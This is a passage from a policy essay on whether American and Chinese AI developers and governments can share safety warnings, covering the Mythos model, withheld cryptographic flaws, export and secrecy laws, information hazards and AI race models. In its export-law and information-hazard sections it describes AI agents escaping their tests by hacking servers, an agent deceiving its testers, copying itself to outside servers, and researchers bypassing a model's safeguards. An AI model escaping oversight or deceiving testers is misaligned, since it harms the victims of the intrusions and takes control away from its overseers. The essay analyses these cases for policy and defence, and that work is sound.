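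At a Track II meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to share Mythos, and the company refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retells a New York Times report, adds that American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and that the White House National Security Council was alarmed. The think tank may have wanted to protect Chinese banks, but the same model would have helped Chinese intelligence attack American ones, and Anthropic had no obvious way to limit it to defence. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access could help Chinese defenders but want to keep it off the agenda of the official talks, because it has become "politically radioactive" in Washington.

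China's most senior public response came in September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In the CAC's journal, Chen described Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and a risk to China's critical infrastructure, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Beijing's worry is understandable, since about 200 foreign organisations had a tool for finding flaws in software that China also runs.

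### Did the repairs reach China anyway?

Sharing the flaws a model has found gives away less than sharing the model itself. Someone with the model can search any program for new weaknesses for as long as the access lasts, whereas a list of flaws covers only particular programs, and each entry loses most of its value once users install the repair. Anthropic could therefore keep Mythos from every Chinese institution and still protect Chinese users from many of the flaws it had found.

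This was simplest for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published its progress as of 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed at that severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers (some unchecked) | 530 |
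| Repaired | 75 |
| Described in a public advisory | 65 |

The 75 repairs were available in China as soon as they were available in California, as the Log4j update was. Nobody appears to have published how many Chinese users installed them. Repairs to commercial products such as Windows or Firefox also normally reach Chinese customers through updates.

The other 455 reported flaws were still open in May. Chinese users, much like American users outside the programme, had to wait for already overloaded volunteers to repair them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A typical serious flaw took two weeks to repair. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

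If a maintainer works for a Chinese company whose products contain the faulty code, China's two-day rule could oblige the company to tell the industry ministry long before the 90 days are over. Anthropic has not said whether it treats projects with such maintainers differently.

Chinese users were at the greatest disadvantage when their software was made in China. The makers of a Chinese payment app or hospital system could not have Mythos search their private code, as Microsoft and Apple could, and no American partner had a reason to do it for them. They could use weaker models, including Chinese ones, and Epoch AI's doubts about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws suggest that these models would find some. The disadvantage may also be brief, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

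Anthropic's partners at first agreed to keep their findings confidential, but in May the company let them publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic kept the model itself restricted.

### Weaknesses in the encryption itself

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key, and the bank proves its identity. Both steps rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. One widely used system, RSA, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and is at least as common on the web. If someone finds a shortcut for solving one of these problems, no single company can issue a repair, and everyone who relies on it has to move to a system based on other mathematics.

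On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not disclose any algorithm's name, their methods or the exact dates. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw is in elliptic-curve cryptography, that Anthropic found it in October, and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. If those dates are right, American officials probably knew about the flaw when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

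The allies learned of the discovery next. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The Centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA". *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency joined the public call for faster migration. Eight American technology companies also joined, and at least one of them, Cloudflare, had received a private briefing.

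The public heard about the flaw on 2 December, in two American statements that were hard to reconcile. In one, the NSA warned of a major threat and told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes both. Three days later, officials and the two companies coordinated their messages, after what *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) calls a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

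### What China and Russia could learn

Chinese readers learned of the warning from the news within hours; Xinhua carried it on 3 December. On 7 December the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily tried to work out what the Americans were withholding. Its reporter noticed that the US statements referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and inferred that more than one finding remained unpublished. The article also relied on social media posts by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. In Russia, Antipov (2026) also reported the British confirmation in *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* and noted that the agencies had not identified the ciphers.

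There appears to be no public record that Washington told Beijing anything beyond this, and no official Chinese response. The published questions from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular briefing on 4 December do not include one on encryption. The American and British statements don't mention any notice to Moscow or to a neutral government. Washington could still have sent a confidential message. Even a working incident channel might not have covered the case, since it involved a finding about what AI models can do, and the weaknesses had not yet caused any harm.

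The public warning still gave Chinese organisations the most useful advice, which was to change their encryption. The NSA's recommended standards are public, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect those standards. Some of the repair will also reach China without any government decision. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain elliptic-curve keys used to verify websites' identities, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*. A Chinese website that depends on such a key will have to replace its certificate by then or lose its Chrome visitors. The choice of keys is also a strong hint about where the problem lies.

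China lacks the detail it needs to set priorities, so a Chinese bank with limited staff can't tell which systems to replace first. China's national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, also uses elliptic curves, but on a different curve from the one Chrome is phasing out. An attack on elliptic curves in general would threaten SM2, but an attack on one particular curve might not. Outsiders also disagree about RSA. Prince's advice included it, but the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

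### The results that Anthropic published in full

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published other AI discoveries in cryptography in full. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie much post-quantum encryption. Anthropic released four papers with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One paper sets out a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. 凤凰网科技's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026) described the release to Chinese readers that week.

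A cryptographer in Beijing can run those proofs without trusting Anthropic, which is impossible with the December findings. The new attack needs a powerful quantum computer, which nobody is known to have, and a panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the American post-quantum standards. Anthropic could therefore release the lattice results to everyone at once with little risk, whereas publishing the other weaknesses might have given attackers a way to attack systems now in use.

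### When word gets out early

One argument for telling only a few people about a flaw is the disruption a leak can cause. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it and reported them, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked before the repair was ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the maintainers could fix them, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

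PHP shipped emergency fixes on 21 October. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Most of the known harm therefore came from precautions. A flaw that takes longer to repair could have done more harm. PHP's maintainers needed one emergency release, while Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace the flawed cryptography in their own systems, even though they know exactly what is wrong with it.

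### Why the rival comes last

In these cases, the finder usually first told whoever could fix the flaw. The finder's own government heard early, followed by allied governments and companies, and then the public, with rivals learning only what was made public. Finders told their government sooner when a flaw wasn't in anyone's product. Anthropic could report a bug in wolfSSL to its maintainers, but nobody maintains the mathematics of elliptic curves, so the companies went to the US government.

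There are good reasons for most of this order. Only the maker can repair a product, and each additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw could leak it. The US government can warn its own networks and share secrets with Britain under long-standing arrangements, but it has no such arrangement with China. It also has the same motive for secrecy that it has with software flaws, because its intelligence agencies may be able to read rivals' messages until those rivals change systems.

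That motive also worries some American allies. European experts fear depending on American intelligence for such findings, according to a Politico report that the Ukrainian agency UNN relayed on 8 December. The NSA already has influence over models that the public has never seen. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens its role to a secret regulatory regime, and *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Such an agency may keep a finding it receives first for longer than defenders elsewhere would like.

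The main objection to putting rivals last is that their users share networks with everyone else. Encryption works only if both ends of a connection support the same method. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But if a British manufacturer sends designs to a supplier in Guangdong whose server supports only older methods, the connection has to use one of those or fail. An eavesdropper could store that traffic now and decrypt it later, which the NSA says adversaries are already preparing to do. Ordinary software flaws create a similar problem, because criminals use hijacked computers in one country to attack targets in another.

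How much this matters depends on how long the rival has to wait for the repair. For the open-source flaws that maintainers had fixed by May, Chinese users waited no longer than Americans outside Glasswing. If the reported dates are right, Chinese users got a general warning about the cryptographic weaknesses one to two months after Washington did, and they still don't have the details.

Secrecy also offers less protection when others can repeat the discovery. OpenAI reportedly reached much the same result within about a month of Anthropic, and the two companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese laboratory now knows there is something to find, and roughly where to look. If it finds the next such flaw first and discloses it in the same order, it will tell its own government early, and American users will have to wait for the public notice.

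## What do secrecy laws and export rules forbid?

Suppose an engineer at an American laboratory finds that an agent under test has escaped onto the internet and broken into a company's server, and wants to warn a laboratory in Hangzhou that day. The American laboratory's lawyers could probably approve a plain warning in time, because US export rules mainly restrict tools and technical know-how. An engineer in Hangzhou with similar news for California would face vaguer laws that leave more to officials' judgement.

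### What counts as an export

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology". *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's export control staff (DTSA), gives the legal definition of technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. Other information is outside the rules, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The training recipe for an AI agent is probably technology, but a message reporting that the agent got through a network filter and attacked two companies probably isn't, because it doesn't tell anyone how to build or run anything.

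Technology needs an export licence only if a specific rule requires one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items, and most technology that isn't on it can go to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and Americans need a licence to send them almost anything the rules cover. In January 2025 it added Zhipu AI, whose chief executive has signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. An American laboratory could tell Zhipu what happened in an incident, but it would need a licence to send unpublished technology. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so lawyers take doubtful cases seriously.

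A conversation inside the United States can also count as an export. If an American engineer shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export", unless the colleague is a permanent US resident. Incident teams at American laboratories include many foreign nationals, so the rule can affect an investigation well before anyone considers warning another country.

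Publication removes most of these problems. The export rules don't cover unclassified technology once anyone can get it without restriction, and eCFR's *Published*, a continuously updated online text of this exemption, lists posting on a public website as one way to publish. A second exemption covers fundamental research whose results the researchers intend to publish. The first exemption also lets an author send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before publication, if the author intends to make it public once it is accepted. An American team could therefore show a draft incident report to a Chinese co-author weeks before publishing it, but couldn't use this exemption to share a confidential warning that it never meant to publish.

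### Hacking tools and government recipients

AI incidents increasingly involve hacking, which has its own export rules. These rules cover software made to create, deliver or control "intrusion software", and the know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, is not a controlled cybersecurity item. Descriptions of attackers' methods and alerts telling a company that someone may have broken into its network aren't controlled cybersecurity items either. Exploits built for military use may fall under separate and stricter arms rules.

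A US licence exception lets Americans send controlled tools to private companies in China for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Under both terms, the recipient must be responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. Sharing for general research doesn't qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the exception because defenders constantly exchange technical data and code about break-ins, and it calls fast sharing vital to securing the internet.

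That condition suits ordinary software better than AI. If a Chinese company's product has a flaw, the company is clearly responsible for repairing it. If the flaw is in an American model and a Chinese laboratory merely has a similar model, the laboratory could argue that it needs the material to repair its own. BIS wrote its guidance before AI agents could plan and carry out break-ins themselves, and the guidance doesn't address this case.

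The exception excludes the Chinese government, so sending controlled tools to a "government end user" in China needs a licence even when the purpose is to repair a flaw. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* defines such users to include government-run research institutions, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and telephone companies in which a state holds at least 25% of the voting shares. The definition would cover CNCERT (China's national response team) and probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Unlike CNCERT, national response teams in some other restricted countries, such as Israel, can receive these tools without a licence.

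One BIS example would worry organisers of Track 1.5 meetings. An American security specialist plans to train a corporate partner's incident responders in a restricted country, then learns the partner has also invited a few government officials. The specialist now needs a licence for any controlled material at the event. A talk about what went wrong would still be allowed, but demonstrating a controlled attack tool to the same audience might be illegal.

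### Model weights and the June 2026 order

The United States currently has no special export category for model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration removed the category on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

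Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that model weights probably still count as technology, but aren't on the list of sensitive items. An American developer could therefore apparently send them to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. But few developers would want to give a competitor their most valuable asset, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can intervene overnight.

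On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed another American company's warning to officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

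On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Commerce ended the original directive on 30 June. However, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote on 14 July that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Both accounts could be right if the limits on Mythos 5 continued by agreement after the directive ended.

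The letter's legal theory could affect incident sharing more than the letter itself did. For years BIS had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no code or technology. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on BIS's website. The June letter treated sending prompts to a model and reading its answers as an export of the model. If that view prevails, an American developer might need a licence before letting a Chinese institute test a reported fault on the developer's own servers.

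*Harvard Law Review* calls this reading "a considerable stretch", because a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think BIS doesn't yet have that power.

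### When the information is classified

A company's own incident file is not normally classified. Executive Order 13526, the main American order on classification, covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If a developer gives CAISI a copy of the file, it can still discuss the original. This changes if the developer did the tests under a classified contract, or if an agency adds intelligence about who was behind an attack.

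The agency that classified the information then has to approve its release to a foreign government. In an emergency, the order lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people not normally eligible to receive it, in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. American officials could use this provision to warn Beijing about an AI system that was endangering people. It would be harder to use for a finding that a system behaved dangerously but had not yet hurt anyone.

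### China's secrecy and data laws

Chinese law gives officials more room to decide afterwards that something was secret. The State Secrets Law covers information in fields including science, technology, the economy and diplomacy if a leak could harm national security or interests. A revised version that took effect in May 2024 also requires protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if they leaked.

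The duty to protect work secrets applies to state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets, so it probably covers a state laboratory but not a private developer with no government work. When a company reports a failure to the CAC, the CAC's record of the report may become a work secret. CAC officials would then need permission to tell a foreigner facts that the company could have shared itself.

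China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. A Chinese company would need that approval before sending its server records to the FBI to help trace an attacker. The ban doesn't mention foreign companies or testing bodies, so it would probably not stop the same company from writing to Anthropic or CAISI.

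Other data rules apply to any foreign recipient. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if misused. The CAC has 45 working days to decide and can take longer. Since March 2024, companies have not had to apply for an assessment of data that no authority has designated as important, which helps a developer that wants to share ordinary test records. An operator of power stations or railways would find it harder to be sure that its records are exempt.

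The Counter-Espionage Law is the vaguest of these laws. Since July 2023 it has covered illegally providing foreigners with documents or data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets, but the law doesn't specify which ones qualify. A Chinese engineer who answered an American's private questions about a failure at a power company could be taking a serious risk, particularly if the American worked for a government.

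China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it added several computing technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including voice-based AI interfaces, methods for discovering software flaws, and techniques for writing malicious code and attacking networks. Exporters of these technologies have to apply to the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to make a first decision.

### One incident file, sent both ways

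The American engineer's file might contain a plain account of events, the system logs, the prompts the testers gave the agent, the code the agent used to break in, and the model's weights. Export and secrecy rules would treat these items roughly as follows, assuming nothing is classified and the Chinese laboratory is private and not on the Entity List.

| American developer | Send to the Chinese laboratory | Publish | Pass through the US government |
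|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System logs | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Prompts | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Attack code | Exploit, yes; controlled delivery tool, only to help with a repair | Usually legal, but dangerous before a repair | Yes |
| Model weights | Apparently yes, unless an order names the model | Yes | Yes, though hardly ever needed |

The logs and prompts need checking first. Logs can reveal details of the developer's equipment and software that count as "technology" under export rules, or information about the victim that privacy law and contracts may protect. Most prompts are harmless, but those used to test whether a model can help make biological weapons may include controlled information about producing a pathogen. If a customer wrote the prompts, as in a misuse case, privacy law may also prevent the developer from sharing them.

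Going through the government can help, as with the attack code. BIS says that a US agency, or someone acting on its behalf, doesn't need a licence to export cybersecurity items. CAISI could therefore send CNCERT a controlled tool that the developer could not lawfully send on its own. CAISI would still have to decide to send it, and intelligence officials might object to giving a Chinese government body working attack software.

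If a private Chinese developer had the same kind of file, with no state secrets in it, the position would be different:

| Chinese developer | Send to the American laboratory | Publish | Pass through the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account | Probably, if it reveals no unrepaired flaw | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, if officials approve |
| System logs | Only after checking for important and personal data | Same checks | Yes, if officials approve |
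| Prompts | Usually | Usually | Yes, if officials approve |
| Attack code | Probably needs a licence | Largely forbidden | Yes, if officials approve |
| Model weights | Usually | Yes, as many developers do | Hardly ever needed |

The weights are the easiest of the five for a Chinese developer to share, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have published theirs for years. The plain account could be harder to share if China's 2021 vulnerability rules cover a model's behaviour, because those rules limit what foreigners may be told about unrepaired flaws. The rules also forbid anyone to publish tools made to do damage by exploiting flaws.

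In both the United States and China, the developer can approve a simple account of an incident itself if no special restriction applies. For more sensitive items, it would need approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security in the United States. In China, it would need approval from the Cyberspace Administration for important data, or from the commerce authorities for restricted technology. If it is unclear whether something is a Chinese state secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. None of these offices was set up to answer urgent questions about AI incidents, and their normal deadlines are far too long for an accident that is still under way.

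### How much is caution?

On paper, American law lets a developer send a plain account of what happened, which is the most useful part of a warning. But unclear rules can stop people from sharing even what the law allows. The best American evidence of this comes from tests for biological weapons risk, where laboratories want help from foreign experts. According to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), an American evaluator who sends test results to a British colleague in California may be making a deemed export to Britain. A licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests in weeks. A company may therefore use only American testers or test less.

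OpenAI complained about this in a submission to the White House in October 2025. It listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general permit so that companies would not need individual licences. The complaint is good evidence that the rules cause trouble, though OpenAI had an interest in lighter regulation. It also concerns an unusual field, because information on how to produce dangerous pathogens is on the control list. A report of an AI agent deceiving its testers would rarely contain anything so sensitive.

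The order behind Anthropic's shutdown in June applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too. The government also gave little public explanation of the bypass that had alarmed it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* criticizes private letters of this kind for leaving industry "in the dark" about the threat. Other developers could have used a description of the bypass to test their own safeguards, and export law probably would not have stopped Anthropic from giving them one.

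In China it is harder to tell what the law forbids from what people avoid out of caution, because the laws are vague and officials can apply them as they see fit. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main database of academic papers, suspended foreign universities' access to some dissertations and conference papers, citing new rules on exporting data, although anyone in China could still read them. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Engineers also know that Alibaba Cloud got into trouble after its warning about Log4j, even though the warning was legal.

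Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a company in either country wrote a warning for the other but withheld it because of these laws. Such a case would probably stay private. Or perhaps few companies have wanted to send a warning, in which case clearer rules would change little.

### The case for the rules

Each government has good reasons to control at least part of the file. An exploit helps a defender test a repair, but a tool that delivers it to thousands of machines would let the recipient start an attack at once, so American law treats the two differently. The June order also responded to a real danger. Mayer Brown criticizes its legal basis but accepts that the public record supported the government's fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. Publishing the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards before Anthropic had fixed them would have first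 helped people who wanted to misuse the model.

Export controls can even encourage safety work. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled biological information to a foreign user. The developer therefore has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal.

China's ban on giving data to foreign law enforcement resembles laws in other countries. A 1968 French law restricts handing certain business information to foreign authorities, and American law generally stops internet companies from giving the contents of customers' messages directly to foreign police. Governments want such requests to go through official channels, where they can check them. China's Counter-Espionage Law is harder to defend because nobody has defined its limits, so engineers can't know how to obey it.

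Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS to publish clear guidance and create an exemption for genuine safety tests. They suggest limiting the exemption to foreigners from low-risk countries, which would make it easier to work with a British or Canadian expert but probably not with a laboratory in Hangzhou.

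## Could warning a rival do harm?

The plain incident account that an American laboratory could lawfully send to a rival in Hangzhou might still show a weapons programme what to try, or show a competitor how far ahead the sender is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that does harm as it spreads, and an incident report can contain several such hazards.

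### What a warning gives away

Suppose an American laboratory finds that its new model can guide an amateur through the hardest step in making a toxin, and it wants a Chinese laboratory with a similar model to add a safeguard. Telling the Chinese testers that such models can now help with that step would be enough for them to start work. But anyone who wants the toxin and reads the warning would also learn that it is worth trying, and which step to ask about. If the American laboratory attached the prompts that worked, a reader would need only the model to get the same help.

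The damage depends on who reads the warning. A state weapons programme employs people who already know the step, so it would learn more about the model than about the toxin. A criminal who read a leaked copy of the warning might learn about both.

The risk also depends on which ability the warning describes. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a bioweapon, from evasive ones that help an AI system escape its operators, such as copying itself to an outside server. They think sharing tests for evasive abilities is safer, because it is hard to see how a rival could use an AI system's escape from oversight as a weapon against another country. But they warn that tests of how well a model acts on its own could help people build better agents. The break-ins of summer 2026 are a harder case because the agents escaped their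 tests partly by hacking, so a full account would also explain how to attack servers.

The usual reply to this objection is partial disclosure, in which the sender leaves out the prompts or code that produce the behaviour. In the toxin case, the laboratory could supply questions about a harmless compound that takes the same skill to make. Even so, a reader can learn a lot from what a notice covers, as a Chinese newspaper did from December's encryption warnings. A vaguer warning is safer but may be useless. If the American laboratory merely advised its competitor to test for biological risks, it would tell the competitor nothing new.

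Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure those percentages before sending a message, but a sender who applies the rule must at least consider both effects. Where technical details are too risky to share, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing instead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests discussing how each country governs its models and avoiding core technical information. This advice suits a scheduled meeting, but general talk about governance would not help a laboratory whose agent has the same unrepaired fault.

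### Which subjects are safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues have a more systematic way of judging what rivals can safely work on together. They look for four risks. Joint work on AI safety could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. It could also let a dishonest partner do damage directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate four areas of work against these risks:

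| Area of joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

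Protocols are safest because they record what everyone already knows. They can still become political, since states and companies often use standards bodies to promote their own interests.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The partners can limit each check to facts they have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Checks still carry some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might notice how its security works, and a partner could build a flaw into the checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing the risk of such flaws by developing the tools in public and paying people to find bugs.

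Evaluations are riskier because the methods testers use to find the limits of a model's abilities can also make it more capable. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress. Tests involving weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge that governments often keep secret. The simpler problem with shared infrastructure is that a partner could use computers meant for safety research to train something else.

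Bucknall and colleagues classify standards for AI incidents as protocols. These standards would include a common definition of an incident and rules on what to report to whom. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on a blank reporting form at little risk. Filling it in is more like sharing an evaluation, because the sender has to say what a model did. A report of a failed network filter would reveal little, but one saying that a model can break into a particular kind of server could reveal a good deal.

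*MAD problem* suggests that both countries could instead agree on tests and keep the results to themselves. The article cites Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from data that helps development. Shared tests would help each side find its own faults, but neither side would learn from them about an accident that had already happened.

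The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they concern joint research rather than single messages. None of the sixteen is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say even the riskier areas may be worth pursuing. However, they published in 2025, before AI models began finding thousands of serious software flaws, so their rating for evaluations is probably now too low where hacking is concerned.

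### Can more information make a race more dangerous?

A warning that contains no dangerous technique could still do harm by changing how fast each side tries to develop AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examined this with a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its own "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

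Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 both know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader took every precaution, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, so that the follower could do no better than draw level, even with no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader could take every precaution without being overtaken.

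Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability, *µ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
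| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A high *µ* means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer in every setting. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. But if everyone's capability is public, even two strong teams may learn that they are nearly equal, which leads the leader to take fewer precautions. Openness can also help. In the last row, where enmity is lower and skill counts for less, a team that knows it is behind is more willing to let the leader win safely.

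In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With *m* at 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time, so cutting corners gains a state little. The chance of winning rises to about 65% with *m* at 6 and 88% with *m* at 20.

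In both models, enmity makes a race more dangerous, and learning its own capability never makes a state safer. The models differ on whether rivals should know each other's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that, public information is safer, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

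Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to build its own intercontinental missiles. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. However, the launch of the Sputnik satellite accurately showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and this prompted Washington to speed up. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

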